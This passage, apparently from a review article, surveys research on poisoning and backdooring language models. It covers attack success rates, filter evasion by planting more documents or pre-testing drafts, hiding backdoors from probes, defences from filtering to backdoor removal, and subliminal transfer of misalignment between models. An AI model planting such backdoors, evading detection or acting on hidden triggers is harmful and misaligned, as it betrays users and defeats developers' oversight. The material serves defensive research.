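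| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% in 32 attempts, 0.07% in one |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% in 32 attempts, 1.8% in one |

The studies measured different things, even with similar amounts of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its training set grew together. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the training set stayed at 100 billion tokens, so a larger share of poisoned text always meant more poisoned documents, and the results cannot show whether the share or the number mattered. The studies also tested different behaviours at different points. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents had gone through three more stages.

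Hu and colleagues trained some models on smaller corpora, but only once each, and the results were erratic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents wrote the attacker's command in response to 20.8% of requests containing the rare string. That rate is about five times the average for models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as much poisoned data.

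### What later training removes

Early evidence on whether backdoors survive later training was mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write safe code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. The behaviour survived safety training, especially in larger models. But they created the backdoor by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who posts text on the web cannot do.

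Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then post-trained the models on clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and it worked even when only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, was poisoned. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private information. A third needed no trigger and biased the model towards certain products or false facts.

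The fourth attack was meant to make the model answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. Safety training may also have countered this attack directly, because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but does little to stop it from producing gibberish or repeating prompts.

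Persistence is hard to predict even for similar attacks. The company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted nearly vanished in post-training, despite a similar share of poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, the German-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

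Clean post-training made the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents work more often. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models wrote the attacker's command on 30% of requests with an ordinary path, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The figure rose to 92% after the first stage of post-training and hardly changed over the next two. The pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests, so a developer who tested only that model could have badly underestimated the danger.

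### Poisoned preferences

An attacker who labels preferences has less control than one who writes documents, because the labeller only chooses between answers that a model has written. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated the dishonest annotator described earlier. Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot required mislabelling about 5%. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot must produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reward them.

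Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to test 22 models in *PoisonBench*. In one test, they altered 3% of the comparisons so that the model would mention a chosen company or political topic after a trigger. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the least affected model and by 82 points in the most affected.

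A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it reliably. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used for DPO. After training, two models preferred the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. This may be because DPO compares two answers and does not directly train the model to write the preferred one.

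Poisoned preference data is more dangerous when an earlier training stage is also poisoned. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, apparently with one attempt at each. Clean preference training then cut this rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested the model then would think the backdoor was gone.

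The backdoor came back in the larger models, however, when the team also poisoned 5% of the preference data used for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. The same preference poison had almost no effect on its own. With DPO, a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with every triggered request after the team poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs. It complied with 93% when only the pairs were poisoned, at 1.5%, and with none when only the refusals were poisoned, at up to 4%. A round of clean DPO before the poisoned reinforcement learning largely prevented the backdoor's return. Checking each stage separately could therefore miss two datasets that are harmful only in combination.

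### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models generally picked up harmful answers and political bias faster. The trend was similar for a backdoor that put security flaws into code, but it was not statistically significant. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison.

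Results from preference data are less consistent. Fu and colleagues' poisoned comparisons raised mentions of the attacker's targets by 67 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and by 12 points in the 13-billion version. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

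The difficulty of the behaviour may explain part of this. Almost any language model can produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues' attack worked at every size they tried. Writing a particular command in a suitable situation takes more skill, and Hu and colleagues' success rates rose steeply with size. However, Hu and colleagues trained their larger models on the same amount of text as their small ones. A developer would normally train larger models on more text, which might offset some of the increase.

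### From the experiments to a commercial model

The largest of these pretraining runs trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, whereas Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. In a corpus of that size, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 1 token in 24 million. The number of poisoned documents needed may still be the same at that scale, but no experiment here comes close to testing it. Commercial developers also often add midtraining, and Hu and colleagues do not know how well their backdoor would survive it.

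The planted behaviours were also simple. Hu and colleagues' agent only had to reproduce a command it had memorised. They leave open whether pretraining poison could make a coding agent insert a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it edits, which would be more useful to many attackers and harder to notice. Anthropic warns in its summary of the 250-document study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors in code or bypass safety training than to make a model produce gibberish.

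All the pretraining experiments also assumed that the poisoned documents reach the training set. Graf and colleagues measured a success rate of about 1 in 25 for comments. At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the training set. Gibberish would probably get through less often, because some filters reject improbable text. Hu and colleagues' declarations might get through more often, since they read like ordinary technical writing.

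Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem was already getting pages into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. The small number of documents needed is therefore less useful to attackers than it sounds, but this does not make defence easy. Souly and colleagues point out that a growing corpus gives an attacker more places to plant text, while the number required hardly changes. Filtering can also increase a model's exposure to poison, because a pipeline like Olmo 3's repeats high-scoring pages in training, and a well-written poisoned page could be among them.

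## Can poison be found in the data or in the finished model?

Developers filter training data mainly for quality, but some of the steps also remove poison. Deduplication is the simplest. Software splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and treats documents that share most of these runs as copies. An attacker who posted the same page 250 times would get only one copy into the corpus. The attacker can avoid this by having a language model write 250 different pages, much as Hu and colleagues wrote their declarations in 50 styles.

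Anomaly filters look for documents that differ from the rest of the corpus. A common one uses a small language model to measure perplexity. It would probably catch most gibberish but miss a fluent but false manual page. A developer could also search for rare strings that recur in unrelated documents, but legitimate text contains many of these, such as product codes and error messages. A company's name, which Hu and colleagues used as a trigger, may appear in thousands of legitimate documents.

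### Searching for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a corpus holds one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. The developer's filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It removes about a million clean documents and leaves two or three poisoned ones. That is a good result, since Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and the loss of clean data is small. The loss matters more if the wrongly removed documents are mostly about one subject, such as computer security.

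The flags are nearly useless as a warning, though, because only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A developer who checked a few hundred of them would probably find no poison, and checking them all at one a minute would take one person about eight working years.

An attacker who expects this filter can plant 25,000 documents, 100 times as many, so that about 250 get through and the attack works again. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar estimate for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. To get that much past a filter that catches 99% of poison, the attacker would need to plant about 29 million tokens. A filter that catches 99.9% would raise the amount to 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the corpus.

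Their estimate assumes that the filter never flags a clean document, and it uses shorter documents than Souly and colleagues did. With documents as long as those, the 287 million tokens would become 420 million. Either way, the attacker needs 250,000 documents. The Pravda network published many times that number of articles in a year, so a state could produce enough, but it would still have to get them into the corpus.

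Both calculations assume that each poisoned document has the same independent chance of passing the filter. A careful attacker would test drafts against a similar filter and plant only those that pass, so a 99% catch rate measured on other documents would be a poor guide to how many of the attacker's documents the filter catches. The filter may also fail if someone tampers with it. To check for this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad documents and confirming that the filter still removes them.

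### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Data attribution looks for the training examples responsible for something a trained model does. In the toy model of Australia's capital, for example, suppose w is 4 and v is still 0, so the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 98% with or without the odd string. To explain the answer "Sydney" after the string, an investigator works out what change to each parameter would make that answer more likely, multiplies it by the change that training on a given page makes to that parameter, and adds up the products across the parameters.

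Here the relevant push is −0.98 on both w and v. A planted page pushes both parameters by −0.98, so it scores about 1.9. A page that names Sydney by mistake and lacks the string pushes only w, so it scores about 0.96. A page that correctly names Canberra scores slightly below zero. The planted pages score highest, but only because the investigator already knew the string. Without it, the investigator can only look for pages that make "Sydney" more likely in general, and the planted pages and the honest mistakes both score 0.96.

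In a real model, this calculation covers billions of parameters and every document in the corpus, so it takes about as much computation as another round of training. Researchers use approximations that need less computation but are less exact. The scores also measure the effect of one small training step, whereas a document's real effect depends on all the other documents.

Banerjee and Aarne think it is easier to find the data behind one known behaviour, such as writing insecure code, than to filter out every kind of poison, because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. Investigators still need the exact data used in training, which is one reason to keep tamper-proof records of it. Knowing the attacker's goal may not be enough, since the Phantom Transfer attack survived many data-level defences, including some designed with knowledge of its target.

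### Rewriting everything

A developer can have another model rewrite all the training documents instead of choosing which ones to remove. Rewriting may remove the trigger, the harmful answer or the link between them. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, their method finds the three most similar examples in a collection assumed to be benign. It then gives them and the training example to a model, with instructions to rephrase the training example without any malicious content.

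Five known attacks planted backdoors in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate, apparently with one attempt at each request.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the trained model writes | 49.0% |
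| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Rewriting for safety, without benign examples | 40.2% |
| Rewriting for safety, with benign examples | 30.7% |

Plain paraphrasing accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from changing the wording. The benign examples mattered more against poison without a trigger. When Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, the models' average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% to 69%, with one attempt per request. Rewriting with benign examples cut the rate to 31%, compared with 60% for rewriting without them.

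The method takes little computation. Rewriting 800 examples took just over a minute on one graphics processor and made the whole process, including training and testing, about 38% longer. At that speed, a thousand processors could rewrite a billion examples of similar length in about a day, though most pretraining documents are longer. Rewriting a clean dataset this way did not lower any of the four models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

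Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the benign examples make a benign rewrite more likely. The proof assumes that the rewriting model is in either a benign or a malicious state. By Bayes' rule, seeing the examples multiplies the odds of the benign state by the ratio of their probability in the benign state to their probability in the malicious state. If the odds start even and the ratio is 3, the chance of the benign state rises from 50% to 75%. The proof assumes that the ratio is above 1 because the examples come from a benign collection, so it guarantees some improvement but not a useful amount.

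Each backdoor test used only 800 training examples, half of them poisoned, so the results may not carry over to a few hundred poisoned documents among a billion. A success rate of 31% would also still be useful to many attackers. Rewriting probably works worst on poison like Hu and colleagues' declarations, which do harm through a false statement rather than through wording, because a rewriting model that preserves what a manual says would preserve its false statements too.

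The defence also depends on the rewriting model. Halloran and Bhatt used NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a third party's modified model that anyone can download. "Abliterated" means that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. This helps because a model that refuses to handle harmful text cannot clean it. But *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names, and that individuals uploaded most of them. Abliteration already changes the weights, so a user cannot easily tell whether someone also added a backdoor. A developer who rewrites a corpus this way has to trust the one model that writes all of it instead of every original author.

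### A guarantee from voting

None of these defences can guarantee that a given amount of poison will have no effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) offers such a guarantee for classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed list of labels. The method divides the training data into many separate slices, assigning each example by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. It trains one model on each slice, and the models vote on every new input.

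Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether to allow or block a message, and "allow" wins by 620 to 380. One poisoned example enters only one slice, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, it moves a vote from "allow" to "block", which shrinks the lead by two. After 119 such changes, "allow" still wins by 501 to 499, and one more would produce a tie. So 119 poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. In general, the guaranteed number is the lead minus one, divided by two and rounded down.

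The method guarantees only that poison will not change an answer, which may be wrong even without poison. Another drawback is that each model trains on very little data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, Levine and Feizi guaranteed at least half of the test answers against only nine added pictures. On simple images of handwritten digits, they did so against more than 500.

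The drawbacks of this defence are much greater for language models. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Splitting a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among 501 models gives each about 20 billion, which by the usual rule of thumb is enough for a model with 1 billion parameters. The developer would get 501 small models instead of one large one, and would have to run them all for every token.

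Voting also works poorly for generating text. A sentence can often continue in many reasonable ways, so the models would split their votes and the winning token would have only a small lead. A long answer is only as well protected as the token with the closest vote. No guarantee from 501 models could come close to covering an attacker who can plant 25,000 documents. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of each example, also limits what a small amount of poison can do, but it has its own drawbacks.

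### Searching for the trigger

If poison gets through, the developer or an outside auditor may still find its effects in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne consider it unlikely that asking the model many questions and looking for bad answers would reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to include the trigger by chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is feasible to try every token individually, but there are 10 billion possible pairs and a million billion sequences of three.

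In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how much better than chance an auditor can tell whether a model is poisoned. They trained about 800 backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, turn negative in tone, or speak badly of one famous person. The triggers included a single word, a phrase, references to a politician and a style of slang. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

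The simplest method was the most successful. The team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, into about 150 test prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This tests the ranking more than the search, because the team included the trigger in the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. If the trigger is a single token, an auditor without that knowledge could try the whole vocabulary in several positions. If the trigger is a long phrase, the list would probably never include it. If the trigger is any discussion of a particular person, the prompt need not contain any fixed string, so the auditor would first have to suspect the right person.

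Some of the failures occurred because the model had barely learned the backdoor. In others, the model misbehaved so easily that the trigger did not stand out. One poisoned 4-billion-parameter model classified messages as safe or dangerous, and 97% of random tokens made it classify a dangerous message as safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself, so an auditor might reject it without finding the trigger.

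The team also tried three methods that start from arbitrary text and improve it step by step using the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the text. None of these methods recovered a trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which made the model misbehave but were unrelated to the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes in the input altered the effect of the model's weights on its tendency to refuse, in order to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. Real triggers weakened this connection much more than most jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates that left the connection above 80% of its normal strength removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. But the team uses a 70% cutoff elsewhere, so the method needs testing on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

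Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by accident. The team trained one backdoor with various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but in one model the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. An auditor could set off a backdoor like this with something similar to the trigger. But attackers might make the backdoor more precise by also training on similar phrases that should not activate it.

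Ordinary benchmarks also gave a hint of the poisoning. Most scores barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 percentage points. They fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in those trained to be negative. The team measured these changes against models trained on the same data without the poison, and the auditor in this scenario does not have those models.

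### Looking at the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to recognise when the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes could detect backdoored models, but Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found this detection unreliable and highly sensitive to how much of the training data was poisoned. Probes also work best as monitors while the model is in use, because the activations may look normal until the trigger appears.

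Harabor and colleagues tried to use a similar probe to switch backdoors off. They pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models along the direction the probe had learned, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

Poison is easier to find when a trusted model is available for comparison. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) examined adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train and share to specialise an existing model. In the original model, a direction in the activations controls refusal. Five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much more than an adapter trained on clean data did. Because the comparison included only one clean adapter, it is hard to know how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless one.

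In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues did measure false alarms. They planted backdoors by editing a few neurons, then had AI agents build detectors that don't need a clean model for comparison. The detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. The base-rate problem applies here too, because if 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had such a backdoor, the detectors would flag about nine of them and 96 clean models.

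Attackers can also try to hide backdoors from such methods. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep their activations close to those of the original model whenever the trigger was absent. The procedure ruined the largest model. In the others, backdoors that produced a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time. Backdoors that stopped refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary poisoning. Hiding a backdoor this way therefore seems possible for some behaviours, but it takes the attacker roughly twice as much computation.

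### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Antipov's Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (November 2026) describes three methods, two of which reportedly reduced attack success from almost 100% to between 0 and 10% in some tests. One of these two removes suspicious directions from an adapter. The other steers a backdoor into a separate block of the model during training so that the developer can switch it off before release.

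The third method, for backdoors about which the defender knows nothing, comes from a paper presented earlier in the year, Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026). The defender deliberately plants new backdoors in copies of the suspicious model and observes which parts of the model change. In detail, the method has four steps:

1. Make six pairs of copies. Train one copy in each pair on clean examples plus a new backdoor, and the other on the clean examples alone.
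2. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. Changes due to ordinary training largely cancel out, which leaves the changes due to the new backdoor.
3. Score each component of the model by how much it changed and how consistently it changed in the same direction across the six pairs.
4. Reset the highest-scoring components in the suspicious model, then train it briefly on 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

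Li and Kim tested the method on two Llama 2 models, with backdoors that made the model either insult the user or refuse harmless requests. Each attack success rate in the table is an average over five kinds of attack, apparently with one attempt per prompt.

| Parameters and behaviour | No defence | Clean training only | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, hostile tone | 28% | 29% | 2% |
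| 13 billion, hostile tone | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| 7 billion, refusal | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| 13 billion, refusal | 88% | 88% | 26% |

Training on clean data alone did not weaken the backdoor, while the new method removed most of its effect. In the worst case, though, the backdoor still worked a quarter of the time, which is dangerous. When the defender could change only an adapter, the backdoor worked an average of 13% of the time in the same refusal test on the 13-billion-parameter model.

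The method is based on the idea that different backdoors use the same parts of a model. Li and Kim found that the link between trigger and behaviour was spread across many of the layers that process each token separately. The backdoor still worked after they removed the attack's changes from a few layers. With the rest of the model unchanged, they had to remove the changes from at least 12 consecutive layers to disable the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) suggests that backdoors overlap because every backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to get past the same refusal mechanism, whatever its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to ignore one known trigger also weakened backdoors with other triggers.

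One of Li and Kim's tests complicates this explanation. Scoring components only by how much they changed cut attack success from 100% to 10.3%, about the same as the full method (10.7%). Scoring them only by consistency across the pairs left it at 77%. Consistency helped slightly to preserve the model's ordinary abilities but contributed little to removing the backdoors. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning with known attacks, so the method might work less well on one learned in pretraining.

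A low success rate after such treatment does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested several methods for cleaning adapters, including the one from the report by Antipov, Li and Kim that removes suspicious directions. They then trained the cleaned models on five poisoned examples. For most methods, a single pass brought attack success back to between 92% and 100%. The cleaned models also started with far lower error on the poisoned examples than a fresh adapter did, so some of the backdoor had survived.

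The practical danger is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Two passes through the same five examples also gave a clean model the backdoor, with 100% success. An attacker who can poison a later round of training therefore hardly needs the remains of an old backdoor. But a developer who cleans a model and then trains it further on unchecked data should test it again.

Removal can also damage the model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight defences on image classifiers that had almost no poison in their training data and no working backdoor. Seven of the defences reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth wrecked the model. A developer who treats every suspicious model will therefore make the clean ones less accurate too. Researchers usually report how treatment changes a poisoned model's performance, which can mislead if the poisoning had already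 lowered it. In Li and Kim's tests, for example, one attack cut a model's conversation score from 6.3 to 3.5 out of 10. Treatment raised it to 5.7, well above the poisoned model's score but still below the original.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors cannot completely solve the problem, at least in theory. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow too fast as the problem gets larger. The paper gives two main constructions, for auditors with different levels of access.

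The first backdoor works against an auditor who can only ask the model questions. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a small component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Finding even one input on which the altered and original models disagree would mean forging a signature, so no feasible number of questions will reveal the backdoor as long as the signature scheme is secure. However, an auditor who can inspect the weights might notice the added component.

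The second construction works even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training never changes. A malicious trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the rest of the model honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. The numbers look random to everyone else, and distinguishing them from honestly drawn ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

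Both proofs assume that such hard problems exist, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. The second covers only certain simple models, not today's large language models. The proofs address only detection, so they do not rule out methods that remove a backdoor without finding it. Most importantly, the attacker in both proofs controls the training. Someone who can only post documents on the web cannot add a signature checker or choose the model's random numbers, and the backdoors such a person can plant may be much easier to find. The proofs matter most to someone who receives a finished model from a trainer they do not trust, because passing every available test would not prove that model safe.

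## What does a model pick up from another model's outputs?

A developer who trains a model on text written by an untrusted model can inherit that model's problems without running it. Developers usually filter out harmful text first, but this does not always prevent the problem. Experiments since 2025 have shown that the model being trained (the student) can acquire a preference, skill or tendency to misbehave from the model that produced the data (the teacher), even when the data has no visible connection with that trait. This effect is known as subliminal learning.

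### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave the first demonstration. They used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to tell a teacher model to love owls. They then asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything else. The student was a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt. After training on the remaining lists, it preferred owls much more often than before.

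In tests with GPT-4.1, student models trained on a teacher model's number lists mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% when the teacher had no favourite, so training on number lists alone does not explain the higher rate.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, the students trained on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The misaligned teacher's student still became misaligned, while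 students of well-behaved teachers did not.

The evidence suggests that the traits were not passed on through hints that the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to look for the traits in the data, but neither method reliably found anything. Changing the student gave stronger evidence. Lists written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from another company, whereas a meaningful hint about owls should have worked on both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April 2026, therefore says that the two base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

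### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data is about. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each number in its input by a parameter and adds up the results. With parameters θ and input x, its output is θ · x.

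Suppose the teacher acquires a trait that changes its parameters by Δ. Its output on x is now higher than the student's by Δ · x. If the student imitates the teacher on x, the standard rule for reducing squared error changes the student's parameters by η(Δ · x)x, where η is a small step size. Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it goes in the same direction as the teacher's change:

Δ · η(Δ · x)x = η(Δ · x)²

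A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher's change. The student stays where it is only if that change did not affect the output on x.

For example, let both models start at (0, 0) and let the teacher move to (1, 1). On the input (1, 0), the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0, so the student moves to (η, 0). The student's output on (1, 1), an input it never trained on, rises from 0 to η. The teacher outputs 2 on that input. In the owl experiment, (1, 0) would correspond to a request for numbers and (1, 1) to a question about animals.

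Neural networks are nonlinear, but a small change to a network's parameters has a nearly linear effect on its output. The result therefore holds for them to first order, meaning that it holds if we ignore effects that become negligible as the changes shrink.

The guarantee no longer holds if the student has a different starting point. A student that began at (3, 0) would output 3 on the input (1, 0). Training it to imitate the teacher's output of 1 would lower its first parameter, so its output on (1, 1) would also fall.

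Even with a shared start, the theorem does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. On the input (1, −2), the teacher's output falls from 0 to −1, but the student's rises to η. The student moves in the teacher's general direction without copying every effect of the change. The derivation also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's exact output. Students usually train on only the tokens the teacher sampled, which makes the signal much noisier. Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

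Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. A student learned to recognise digits by imitating its teacher, even though it was trained on no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's scores for the digits.

### Tokens, steering vectors and drift

The theorem leaves open what in the numbers carries the trait. One proposal is token entanglement, in which making "owl" more probable may also make certain numbers more probable, because the model computes all these probabilities from the same activations. A teacher that favours owls would then write those numbers more often, and a student that learned to write them would come to favour owls too.

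This explanation seems to be at most partial. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean several things, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, the two may rise and fall together in the model's outputs without either controlling the other. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that students also acquire the trait when they train only on tokens that are not entangled with it. They traced the signal to a few positions in each list where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different numbers. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement has a causal role in number lists, but not the main one.

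Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured the average change that the system prompt made to the teacher's activations. When they cancelled that change while the teacher wrote its lists, with the prompt still in place, students acquired almost none of the trait. Students acquired the trait when the researchers removed the prompt and added that change to the teacher's activations instead. Training shifted the students' activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

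This account also explains why transfer sometimes fails. In Qwen2.5, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model prefer those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences either. Transfer between model families fails, in this account, because each model represents an animal differently.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the shift builds up. They scored each number list by how much more probable the teacher's system prompt made it. The average score is positive because the teacher wrote the lists with that prompt in place, but a single list can score below zero. At the start of training, a list's score was only weakly correlated (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on it would move the student towards the trait. The correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85 when the team trained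 students for 200 steps on groups of lists with similar scores. Each list has a tiny, unreliable effect, and the trait appears only when many of them add up.

Drift is compatible with the steering-vector explanation, since it describes how training could install such a vector. Entangled tokens are more of a competing explanation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared steering vectors with entangled tokens by measuring how each teacher's data changed the student's preference for 30 related traits, such as 30 colours. Adding the teacher's vector to an untrained model predicted the pattern of changes fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. Two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44.

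A developer who tests a student model only for its teacher's known preference could miss the largest change. In 678 of their 900 cases, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

### When the effect appears

Most of these experiments train an adapter instead of the whole model. The most common type of adapter is LoRA. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect is fragile and depends on an arbitrary choice of settings.

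In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this result. They found that the best training step size depends on the adapter's rank, and when they tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

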